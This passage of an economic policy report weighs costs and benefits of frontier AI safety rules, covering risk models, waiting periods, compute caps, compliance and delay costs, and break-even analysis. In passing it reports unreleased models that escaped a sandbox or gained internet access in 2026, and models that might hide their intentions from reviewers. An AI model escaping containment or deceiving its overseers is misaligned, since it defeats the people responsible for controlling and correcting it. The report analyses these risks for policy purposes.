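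One proposal would limit each of three companies to an average catastrophe risk of roughly 1% a month. Together they would reach a 40% chance of catastrophe in about 17 months. If the regime lengthened the AI takeoff to 30 months, the total would be about 60%, so the monthly limit would have to be tighter to keep it at 40%.

Lifland and co-authors call the threshold of 1% a month "enormously high", since American aviation rules allow at most a 1 in 1 billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The expected-cost test, though, compares the threshold with the 75% risk that the group expects without the regime.

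### Gan's models of safety research

Li Gan, who teaches economics at Texas A&M University, has built the most detailed model of how a rule might lower the risk. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan considers an AI company that divides its computing power, or compute, among serving customers, research to make models more capable, and safety research. At any moment, the monthly rate at which catastrophes occur is

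danger = (danger of running the current model + danger of moving to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. The danger of running a model builds up with time, so slower development increases it. The danger of moving to a stronger model depends only on how far capability advances. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. If M is the total danger over the takeoff, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−M).

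Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the danger, so Gan works backwards from the AI Futures Project's figures.

1. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total danger of 1.386.
2. Gan treats the safety-case regime as if it were a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, during which safety research continues as usual. The regime is supposed to lower the chance to 40%, which corresponds to a total danger of 0.511.
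3. Running the existing model during the pause adds a danger of 0.018. The knowledge gained in that year must therefore reduce the later danger from 1.386 to 0.493.
4. That is a reduction of 64% in a year, or 8.3% for each month of ordinary safety research.

Gan then considers moving some of the company's compute from customers to safety research. If the company raises safety research from 5% to 14.8% of its compute and keeps it there, safety knowledge grows about 36% faster and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, equivalent to about two months of service.

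The same sacrifice lowers the risk much more if it is made early. In the best schedule Gan found, the company starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and returns to 5% halfway through the climb in capability, which reduces the chance of catastrophe to 51%. Starting early helps because safety knowledge protects against all later dangers, and three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. Customers also lose less when compute is diverted early, because there is less of it and the models are less useful. At this level of sacrifice, also allowing the company to slow its capability research would lower the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

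Gan repeated the calculation with a starting risk of 25%, which fell to 14%.

| Number | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at full speed | 75%, or 25% in the lower case | Judgement by the AI Futures Project, and a lower value that Gan chose |
| Risk under a safety-case regime | 40%, or 10% in the lower case | Judgement by the AI Futures Project, which Gan scaled down for the lower case |
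| Length of a full-speed takeoff | 18 months | Judgement by the AI Futures Project |
| Initial use of compute | 50% capability research, 5% safety, 45% customers | Gan's assumption |
| Safety learning that needs no dedicated compute | Half | Gan's assumption |
| Danger in the upper half of the capability range | Three-quarters | Gan's assumption |
| Later danger removed by a month of ordinary safety research | 8.3% | Fitted to the judgements above |
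| Risk with front-loaded safety research | 51%, or 14% in the lower case | Calculated from everything above |

The same safety work lowers the total danger by about 48% in both cases, but it removes 32% of the risk in the high case and 45% in the low one. When the danger is very high, a company that avoids one catastrophe often suffers another soon afterwards, so the chance of at least one falls by less. An analyst therefore can't estimate r at one level of risk and assume it holds at others.

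The calculation is useful for comparing ways to spend a given amount of safety effort, but it is not independent evidence that the effort works. Its estimate of how effective safety research is comes from the AI Futures Project's guess that a safety regime would lower the risk to 40%. If safety research had no effect, front-loading it would leave the risk at 75%, and customers would still lose the same services.

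Other rules could raise the risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan also considers minimum shares of compute for customers and safety, which leave the company only 7.7% for capability research. If safety research achieved nothing, these minimums would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend more months running dangerous models without learning to make them safer. Requiring companies to use much older models for their research would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay would come near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

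Gan also tried ten assumptions about how safety research works. The compute minimums lowered the chance of catastrophe under all of them, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The effect of a monthly risk limit ranged from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise. Whether and when safety research is productive therefore matters more than the precise wording of the rule.

### Waiting periods and compute caps

Some proposals come with an estimate of how long they would delay AI progress instead of how much risk they would remove. Amodei has suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland estimates that applying this wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day version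 that Anthropic plans to try would delay such AI by about four weeks if the company kept to it throughout the takeoff.

A rough calculation from Gan's fitted figures puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% with no delay, 72% with one month of delay and about 63% with four. This assumes that all the delay comes at the start of the takeoff and that safety research continues as usual. A waiting period would probably reduce the risk by less, because it spreads the delay over the whole takeoff, and knowledge gained later protects against less of the risk.

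A tighter limit would cause a longer delay. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap on the compute for capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay the takeoff by about a year. They think this most likely wouldn't prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. Their view is consistent with Gan's model, in which a 40% risk remains after a year's pause, but this is weak confirmation because the 40% came from the group Larsen and Dean belong to.

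### Evidence that safety rules work

There is almost no direct evidence that compulsory testing, reporting or security makes AI safer. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and New York's has not yet taken effect. Nobody appears to have compared accidents at AI developers that have such duties with accidents at those that don't.

Counting catastrophes can't show how much risk a rule removes. The rule in the base example lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%. Even if we knew the 1% exactly, we would need roughly 40,000 years of records to tell the two rates apart with reasonable confidence. Smaller failures are easier to study. If a security rule halved the number of AI intrusions from ten a year to five, the difference would probably show within a few years. Researchers would still have to show that fewer small failures meant fewer catastrophes.

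Past failures show that there is risk for a rule to remove. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, cites several recent security failures at AI companies and concludes that hostile states could steal the companies' discoveries. Besides showing that voluntary security is weak, an argument for compulsory security needs evidence that inspectors would find the weaknesses and that companies would fix them. Testing can also create danger, as it did in the break-ins of 2026. A law that required more hacking tests without better isolation could make such accidents more common.

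Workplace safety offers better measurements. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied California workplaces that inspectors had chosen at random from dangerous industries. Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26% compared with similar uninspected workplaces. Because the workplaces were chosen at random, this is strong evidence that a compulsory outside check can improve safety even where employers already have reasons to prevent accidents.

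The comparison only partly applies to AI. A workplace inspector knows that an unguarded saw injures people and how to guard it, but no auditor knows which features of a model reliably indicate that it will behave safely when it is much more capable. The evidence is most relevant to ordinary security, such as limits on who can copy a model's weights, because auditors can check for known weaknesses there. It gives little indication of whether a review would detect a model that hides its intentions.

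### When the risk moves elsewhere

A rule can reduce the risk from the companies it covers and increase the risk from others. Suppose a rule makes development at covered companies 20% less dangerous but drives a tenth of it to developers who are three times as dangerous as those companies were before the rule. Total risk becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.02 times what it was, so r is −2%. Someone who evaluated only the covered companies would conclude that the rule had succeeded. Within the United States, this could happen if work moved to developers below the thresholds in the California and New York laws.

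Most of the debate is about China. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan adds a rival country that is six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. The rival would need a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. With this rival included, a monthly risk limit and a requirement to use older AI models for research both lower the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the chance of one for the world as a whole. Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff, which lets the rival catch up when AI is most dangerous. The result depends on assumptions about the rival, including that its safety research is half as productive as the leader's.

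Lifland and co-authors accept that a country acting alone has limited time, but they think slower American development would also slow China. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones and use American methods, so they would have less to copy. The United States could also speed up again if its lead became too small. In the meantime, it could improve security so that stolen models don't erase the lead.

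Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the concrete measures safety advocates ask for would change the race by perhaps 1% to 2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. Rohit Krishnan replies in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that this holds only in some futures, depending on how fast AI improves, how hard it is to make AI safe, how much regulation slows companies, and how quickly China catches up.

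For the laws now in force, Alexander's estimate is more convincing than Krishnan's objection about displacement, because a company is unlikely to move abroad to avoid publishing a safety framework. The objection matters more for a long pause by one country, which is also the kind of rule that could lower the risk most. Displacement is therefore a stronger reason to make strict rules international than to reject mild ones.

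### Box-ticking and false confidence

In August, Lifland and co-authors described safety-case regulation as their best guess at the ideal regime. By November, the AI Futures Project's blog had published Westover's argument against relying on it now. Westover thinks nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to let development continue. Companies could then carry on as before with official approval. Westover also objects that reviewing deployments does not address models or methods stolen from a company before deployment.

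This affects the risk reduction in the group's example, because the 40% figure applies only if the regime works. If there is an even chance that the regime has no effect, the expected risk is halfway between 40% and 75%, or 57.5%, and r falls from 47% to 23%.

A weak safety review can be worse than none if people trust it. Suppose a test catches half of all dangerous models, but companies and hospitals use approved models twice as widely as they would have used untested ones. The number of dangerous uses then stays the same, and it rises by half if they use approved models three times as widely. Westover adds that rules penalising risky deployments could discourage companies from releasing or testing their models, leaving the public less aware of what AI can do.

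Westover wants direct limits on the use of AI in AI research, partly because these need less judgement to enforce. The day after Westover's article, Lifland supported compulsory risk assessments, government testing, embedded evaluators and a government power to block unsafe models. Lifland expected decisions to block models to be contentious, but preferred that to trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 AI company employees ask for the tools to slow development. Some share the concern about execution, and one signatory, Shengjia Zhao, warns that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

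These criticisms mostly apply to particular rule designs. A legislator can reduce the danger of box-ticking by basing rules on things an outsider can verify, such as how much compute a company uses for capability research or whether a hired attacker can steal a model. Such rules may miss some of the risk, but they are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

### The "Climb to Armageddon" argument

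A more radical objection is that safety measures are harmful precisely when they work. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) ask readers to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so she will die instead of breaking a few bones.

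Applied to AI, the argument has four premises.

1. A serious safety failure will happen eventually.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it comes.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and co-authors argue from a set of premises to the conclusion that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures, and present this as a puzzle about which premise to reject. They don't apply the argument to surgical hygiene or aircraft maintenance, because clean instruments, for example, don't become more dangerous over time.

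An optimist can reject the first premise by arguing that safety will improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and co-authors reply that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect safety takes far more precision than causing harm, and that even a temporary lapse could be disastrous once AI is powerful enough. In the terms of Gan's models, they doubt that safety knowledge can grow fast enough to offset the rising danger. Nobody has measured either rate, so they have shown only that the optimist needs evidence.

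Another reply is that safety measures can both postpone a failure and limit the damage it does. In their climbing analogy, Cappelen and co-authors acknowledge that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, because a falling climber could grab them. They are much less hopeful about limiting the damage from a very powerful AI, since the same human weaknesses would affect those measures and some harm is irreversible.

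How much risk a safety measure removes depends most on what happens after an early failure. Suppose that without the measure, AI causes a $10 billion accident, and people respond by making it permanently safe. The measure prevents that accident, but a $1 trillion one may happen later. In this case, the measure lowers the expected loss only if the chance of the later accident is below 1%. But if the early accident would not have changed anyone's behaviour, the $1 trillion accident is equally likely either way, and the measure saves $10 billion.

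Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who will attack a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it is plainly right if nothing can stop the other two. They answer that AI may be different, because an early disaster might prompt precautions that avert a later one. That is possible, but their conclusion then depends on a prediction about politics. The break-ins of 2026 were early failures of this kind, and they did not end frontier AI development.

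The argument that safety measures can make an eventual failure worse applies to some rules much more than others. A filter that hides a model's faults while its developer makes it more powerful can delay failure until the model is able to do more damage. A cap on capability, or on the compute for capability research, limits that damage, and Cappelen and co-authors mention bans on certain research and restrictions on hardware as possible implications of their view. Incident reporting also counters the effect they fear, because it makes developers more likely to respond to failures while they are still small.

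## What safety rules cost: compliance, delay and lost benefits

In the expected-cost test, the costs of a safety measure are compliance (C), which is mostly staff time, and delay (D). One can be small when the other is large. For example, a one-year pause needs little paperwork, but it holds back everything that depends on better models.

| Measure | Compliance cost | Delay cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents | Very low | Almost none |
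| Testing and outside audits | Low to moderate | Low, unless a release has to wait for the result |
| Securing models against theft | High | Low to moderate, if training waits for the work |
| A waiting period before a new model helps build the next one | Low | Moderate |
| A one-year pause in frontier development | Low, apart from enforcement | Very high |

The rows are ordered roughly from the cheapest measure to the most expensive. The order is partly guesswork because nobody has measured most of these costs.

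### How governments estimate compliance costs

Official estimates of compliance costs usually multiply the hours of work a rule requires by an hourly wage and by the number of firms. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) reviews the estimates that California commissioned for two new sets of privacy rules. One set requires businesses to assess the risks of selling personal information or using software for significant decisions. The other requires them to tell consumers about automated decisions on matters such as loans and jobs, and to let consumers opt out.

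For the risk assessments, the state's economists worked as follows.

1. They asked people in industry how long the work would take and settled on 120 hours per firm in the first year.
2. They averaged the hourly wages of office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61) to get $56.40. The cost per firm is then $6,768.
3. They didn't know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law would have to comply, so they tried a quarter, a half and all of them. The totals were $89 million, $177 million and $354 million, and they reported the average, $207 million.

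The same method put the cost of the automated-decision rules at $835 million, based on 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time per firm. The economists expected the cost in each later year to be 15% to 30% of the first year's.

The wage is the most reliable of these inputs and the number of firms the least reliable. Rinehart objects to averaging the three scenarios and notes that small firms may have to hire consultants at about $148 an hour. If all the businesses did so, the first year of risk assessments would cost $929 million, or 4.5 times the official figure.

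Rinehart also asked three AI models to estimate the hours. Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580 hours for the risk assessments, while ChatGPT gave 90 to 250. Rinehart takes these answers as a sign that officials underestimate the burden, but the models' estimates, like the economists', were not based on experience of complying with the rules. A 2018 Government Accountability Office review of 200 federal paperwork estimates, which Rinehart cites, is better evidence. It found large errors in both directions, with one estimate as much as $270 million too low and another more than 12 million hours too high.

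The European Commission made a similar estimate for its AI Act in 2021, but per AI system. For a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, it expected the supplier to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, which together come to about 5% to 9% of the system's value. Users would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

All these figures are for ordinary business uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The Commission's estimate doesn't include the Act's duties for the most advanced general-purpose models, because legislators added those later. California's $835 million is a very poor estimate of the cost of a frontier safety law. That total is large because tens of thousands of firms would have to comply, whereas the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to a handful of very large developers.

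### What frontier rules cost developers

There appears to be no official estimate of what SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's Code of Practice costs developers. The closest substitute is the US Bureau of Industry and Security's estimate for a rule it proposed in 2024, which would have made companies with the most advanced models or computing clusters report to the bureau every quarter. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and estimated that reporting would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year.

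The bureau didn't convert the 5,000 hours into dollars. At the lawyers' wage in California's estimate, they would cost about $500,000 a year. Trade associations replied that 5,000 hours was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company guessed that each developer would spend $570,000 to $815,500 a year, or $8.6 million to $12.2 million for 15 companies.

The cost guesses differ by about a factor of 20, but this hardly affects the expected-cost test. The highest guess is 0.16% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company subject to SB 53's main duties. Even if the true cost were ten times the highest guess, the industry would pay about $120 million a year, a small part of the $2 billion in the base example. At that cost, a reporting rule would be worthwhile if it prevented one $1 billion accident every eight years.

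Security and technical safeguards can cost much more than reporting. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, distinguish administrative costs, such as producing paperwork, from substantive ones, such as redesigning a product. They cite an estimate that meeting nuclear quality standards accounts for 23% of the cost of concrete in a nuclear plant and 41% of the cost of steel. A rule that required AI developers to protect their models against foreign intelligence services could similarly raise the cost of data centres, though nobody seems to have published a figure.

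Anthropic's recent spending gives some idea of how much safety work costs. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Assuming 150 reassigned staff at $1 million a year each, their work would cost $150 million a year. Anthropic did this voluntarily, so a law requiring the same work would add little to its costs but could add a lot to those of a less careful competitor.

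### Using AI to comply with AI rules

Compliance may become much cheaper as AI improves. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to run safety tests, compile transparency reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators with little human help. They propose an "automatability trigger", which would delay a rule until AI can do enough of the compliance work to bring the cost below a set level. This would especially help small firms, because fixed compliance costs are harder for them to bear.

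The proposal suits rules like California's, where the cost is mostly routine work by thousands of businesses. It suits frontier safety rules less well, because the reporting duties already cost the covered companies little, and an AI capable of auditing a frontier model may itself be powerful enough to need auditing. If legislators waited for the trigger, the rule could take effect after the danger it was meant to reduce had already appeared.

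O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that automation won't remove every cost. It can shorten the testing before a release, but not a fixed waiting period. If AI makes paperwork nearly free, delay will account for most of the cost of safety rules.

### The delays of 2026

OpenAI paused frontier training twice in 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the first pause came in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The second ran from 20 September to 1 October, after another model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

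The September pause didn't affect ChatGPT or the service that lets other companies build on OpenAI's models, the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI also decided not to restart the training run in which the escape happened. The immediate loss was therefore research time and computing work, not service. During the same pause, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). That delay deprived customers of a model they could otherwise have used.

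Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Its chief executive, Amodei, called this "very substantial" in a field where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's other research continues.

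Both descriptions can be right, because a delay can cost a company far more than it costs society. If Anthropic's customers switch to a rival for six weeks, Anthropic loses their payments, but the rival gains them. Society loses only the difference in value between the model those customers wanted and the one they used. A mandatory delay for every developer would prevent much of the competitive loss, but customers would have no newer model to switch to.

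Neither company appears to have put a dollar figure on these delays. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the postponement. Investors evidently didn't expect a disaster for the company, but a one-day rise can have many causes, and it doesn't measure what customers lost.

### A compulsory waiting period

Amodei wants Congress to require his proposed wait of 60 to 90 days and to let a government agency lengthen it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors.

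The wait applies to AI research, so a company could still sell the new model to the public. Customers would therefore lose much less than they would under a ban on releases. Most of the loss from the delay comes from slower progress towards later models.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delays it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than a single wait because each new generation of models has to wait, but it is still fairly short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates are similar, but they are weak confirmation because they come from the same group's modelling.

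The details of a waiting period affect both its cost and its benefit. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the period start when a developer gives an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model. Until the period ends, the developer could use that version only for safety testing, but could continue training it, because a ban on training would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing. An auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for instance if a new model were needed to stop an older one from doing damage.

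To put a price on such a delay, suppose that all of AI's future benefits are worth V today and that a rule moves them all back by τ years. If ρ is the yearly discount rate, the one-off cost is

V × (1 − e^(−ρτ))

At a discount rate of 3%, a delay of 126 days costs about 1% of V, and a delay of one year costs about 3%. If V is $100 trillion, an invented figure, the 126-day delay costs about $1 trillion.

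Waiting periods are much easier to defend as protection against human extinction than as protection against ordinary accidents. Extinction would destroy V along with everything else, so a four-month delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about one percentage point, however valuable AI turns out to be. A $5 trillion accident would leave most of V intact. If preventing such accidents were the only benefit, a delay costing $1 trillion would have to lower their probability by 20 percentage points to be worthwhile.

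### A misquoted estimate of the cost of a pause

A figure of about $1.2 trillion over 25 years has circulated as the cost of pausing AI for a year. It comes from Clancy's *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, which estimates what the United States would gain if income per person grew by 2.1% instead of 2% for one year and then returned to its usual rate. Clancy's piece isn't about AI or a pause.

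1. An extra 0.1% of an average income of $90,000 is $90 a year.
2. The average American is about 40 and might work for another 25 years. Across 340 million people, $90 a year for that long comes to $765 billion.
3. Life expectancy normally rises by about 0.1 years annually. Clancy assumed that 5% faster growth would also make this rise 5% faster, adding 0.005 years, or 1.8 days, per person.
4. At $282,000 for a year of life, the extra days are worth $479 billion. The total is $1.24 trillion.

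The total depends heavily on the assumption about health. Using the US government's highest value for a year of life, $1.5 million, would raise the total to $3.3 trillion. Clancy also had to assume that faster economic growth brings proportionally faster medical progress.

The cost of a pause depends on how much growth it prevents. If a year of frontier AI progress adds 0.1 percentage points to growth, losing that progress costs about $1.2 trillion. If it adds a full point, the cost is about $12 trillion. The loss from the deaths of all Americans is valued at $3,400 trillion, so a pause would break even if it lowered the chance of that outcome by about 0.04 percentage points in the first case and 0.4 in the second. This calculation assumes the lost growth is never recovered. The cost would be lower if companies used the pause to develop better methods and then caught up quickly.

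### Lives lost while medicine waits

Delay could also lead to more deaths. About 60 million people die each year, many of them from diseases that advanced AI might help to cure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he entered AI because he expected it to speed up medical research. Although he wants slower development, he considers stopping it "infeasible and undesirable", partly because people would lose its benefits.

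The lives lost to a delay could be worth far more than the lost income. About 3.1 million Americans die each year. If AI could have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay would mean a loss of $31 trillion at $10 million per life, about 25 times Clancy's figure. That is an extreme case, since new treatments need clinical trials and many deaths would happen even with AI. A tenth of that loss would still be $3.1 trillion.

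Charles Jones examined the trade-off between growth and extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma*, published in 2024. In the simplest version, society can use AI for as many years as it likes and then stop. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

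10% > 1% × v

so society should stop once v reaches 10. Jones started v at 6, and it rises as people get richer.

How quickly v rises depends on risk aversion, η. If η is 1, v doesn't reach 10 until consumption has grown about 55-fold, so society should use AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If η is 2, v reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%, so society should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't use AI at all in either case.

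Jones then considered AI that also lengthens lives, which makes society willing to accept much more risk. Suppose AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, and people discount the future by 1% a year. The discounted value of life rises by a third, even if extra wealth is worth nothing, so society would accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 25%. Risk aversion matters less here because people are risking years of life to gain more years rather than more consumption.

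Nick Bostrom took this argument further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which deliberately considers only the interests of people alive today. In his simplest model, the average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy young adult's, about 1 in 1,400 a year, people would live about 1,400 years on average. Launching it would then raise average life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone exceeded 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

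These very high thresholds apply to a choice between AI now and AI never. Most safety rules only postpone AI, so the relevant comparison is between launching now and launching later at a lower risk. Suppose the chance of extinction from launching today is 20% and AI would save everyone still alive if it went well. About 0.75% of people die each year, so waiting a year would be worthwhile for existing people if it lowered the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points. Someone who accepts Bostrom's 97% threshold could therefore still support a one-year delay that lowered the risk from 20% to 19%.

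Bostrom's fuller models account for risk that falls over time, discounting, and the diminishing value of extra years of life. In these models, the best policy is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the finished system. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. His reasoning offers little support for stopping AI development early, when safety research may be least productive, but it fits quite well with testing a finished system before anyone relies on it.

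The best timing also depends on the age and health of the person choosing. An 80-year-old has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, so by the calculation above, a year's wait would have to lower the extinction risk by about 4 percentage points to be worth it for them. For a healthy young adult, a reduction of about 0.06 points would be enough. Bostrom acknowledges that rapid development mostly benefits people who are old or ill. Ethical theories that give extra weight to the worst off favour an earlier launch.

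Medical progress without superintelligence would weaken the case for speed. If people became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait for superintelligence would mean about as many deaths as a wait of less than ten years at present death rates. Bostrom accepts this, but critics point out that he doesn't estimate how likely such progress is. The omission matters because existing AI systems could contribute to that progress during a pause in frontier development.

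In a cost-benefit test, an analyst has to count deaths that occur because a rule slowed medical progress the same as deaths the rule causes directly. Some defenders of regulation object that slowing progress isn't the same as harming patients, since the disease kills them. That distinction may matter for blame or legal liability, but it doesn't change the cost-benefit calculation.

The objection about delayed cures is weak against current laws, which hardly delay anything, but serious against a long pause. Anyone who supports such a pause needs to show that it would lower the risk enough to justify the deaths caused by delaying cures.

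### Deaths from the cost of regulation

A rule might also cause deaths by making people poorer, even if it delays nothing. People with less money spend less on healthy food, safer homes and medical care. *Important question*, a Competitive Enterprise Institute article about federal rules for agencies' own use of AI, puts the figure at one additional death for every $75 million of lost income. At that rate, a rule that cost $1 billion would cause about 13 deaths.

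The article adds that money spent on compliance would often have been invested, so the lost income grows over time. In its example, a $1 billion rule saves 50 lives after five years. Three-quarters of the cost would otherwise have been invested at 7%, and the income loss that causes one death rises by 2% a year. The article concludes that deaths from lost income would cancel out the lives saved after about ten years, but with these figures it would take more than 30 years.

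By the same measure, the $2 billion rule in the base example would cause about 27 deaths a year. Its $5 billion benefit is equivalent to saving 500 lives at $10 million each, so the rule would still save far more lives than it takes. In general, a rule that costs less than $10 million per life saved is well below the $75 million limit. Counting the deaths caused by a rule's cost will therefore rarely change the result of an ordinary cost-benefit test, except when the benefits arrive decades after the costs.

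Adding these deaths to the compliance cost also risks double counting, because the value of income already includes the health and safety people buy with it. Even if the deaths were an entirely separate loss, valuing them at $10 million each would raise a rule's cost by only 13%. The effect is probably smaller for frontier safety rules, since much of the cost falls on the shareholders of very large companies, who are unlikely to give up medical care as a result.

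### When waiting is worth more than it costs

Delay can also have a benefit if people learn something while they wait. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that raises productivity but may turn out to cause serious damage. Industries that have adopted it can't easily go back, and society learns about the danger over time. The best policy in their model is to adopt the technology gradually at first, then faster as disaster comes to seem less likely.

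A simple example with invented figures shows why. Suppose adopting an AI system now brings $10 billion in the first year. There is a 90% chance that it is safe and brings another $200 billion later, and a 10% chance that it causes irreversible damage of $150 billion. Adopting it now is worth

$10 billion + 90% × $200 billion − 10% × $150 billion = $175 billion

Adopting the system immediately would pass a cost-benefit test, because it is much better than never adopting it. But if a year's wait would reveal whether the system is safe, society could wait and adopt it only if it is. That option is worth 90% of $200 billion, or $180 billion, which is $5 billion more than adopting immediately.

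The example depends on both conditions in the model. If society could undo the damage cheaply, it would do better to adopt the system now and withdraw it if something went wrong. If waiting had only an even chance of revealing the danger, it would be worth $172.5 billion, less than adopting immediately. Waiting is worthwhile only if that chance is at least two in three.

Acemoglu and Lensman also found that faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly, if the possible damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains. Faster improvement increases both the benefits lost by waiting and the damage a mistake could cause. The result is about how quickly industries adopt a technology, not how quickly developers build it, so it supports limits on AI in power grids or weapons more directly than a pause in training.

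Years without a disaster are only modest evidence that a technology is safe. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous technology has a 10% chance each year of causing a disaster. After ten years without one, the chance that it is dangerous is still about 8%. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before the tenth.

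Casper and co-authors also argue that governments may never get the evidence they are waiting for unless they require companies to produce it, because companies choose what to disclose. Similarly, people would learn very little from a sixty-day waiting period if the new model sat unused. Compulsory testing during those sixty days would add little further delay and could reveal a fault before the model is used to build its successor. Some faults take longer to appear, especially in models that work for weeks or in large groups, so the best length for the waiting period depends on how quickly tests can find them.

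## Testing the result: break-even analysis and decisions without reliable probabilities

Nobody can measure the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, so an analyst who enters a single number for p will mostly persuade people who already believed that number. With break-even analysis, the analyst only has to judge whether the true chance is probably above or below the break-even probability, 0.4% a year in the base example. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% and someone who thinks it is 3% can both support the rule without settling their disagreement.

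The method is familiar from counter-terrorism, where probabilities are also guesswork. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart asked how many attacks would justify the extra $75 billion a year that the United States was spending on homeland security. They assumed that the spending removed 45% of the risk, and that a car bomb like the one that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010 would do about $100 million of damage. The break-even number is

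$75 billion / (45% × $100 million) ≈ 1,667 attacks a year

or more than four a day. No one needs a forecast of terrorism to see that the spending fails as protection against car bombs. For an attack costing $200 billion, the same sum gives about five attacks every six years, which is still hard to believe but much less absurd.

### The base example with delay and deaths

The base example left out the cost of delaying useful products and the deaths a catastrophe could cause, which could change the result. Suppose the rule's delays cost $10 billion a year, and the catastrophe would kill a million people as well as destroying $5 trillion. Valuing each life at $10 million adds $10 trillion to the loss.

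| Delay cost (D) | Loss (L) | Break-even probability if the rule removes 10% of the risk | Break-even probability if it removes 1% | Net result at p = 1% and r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 trillion | 0.4% | 4% | gain of $3 billion |
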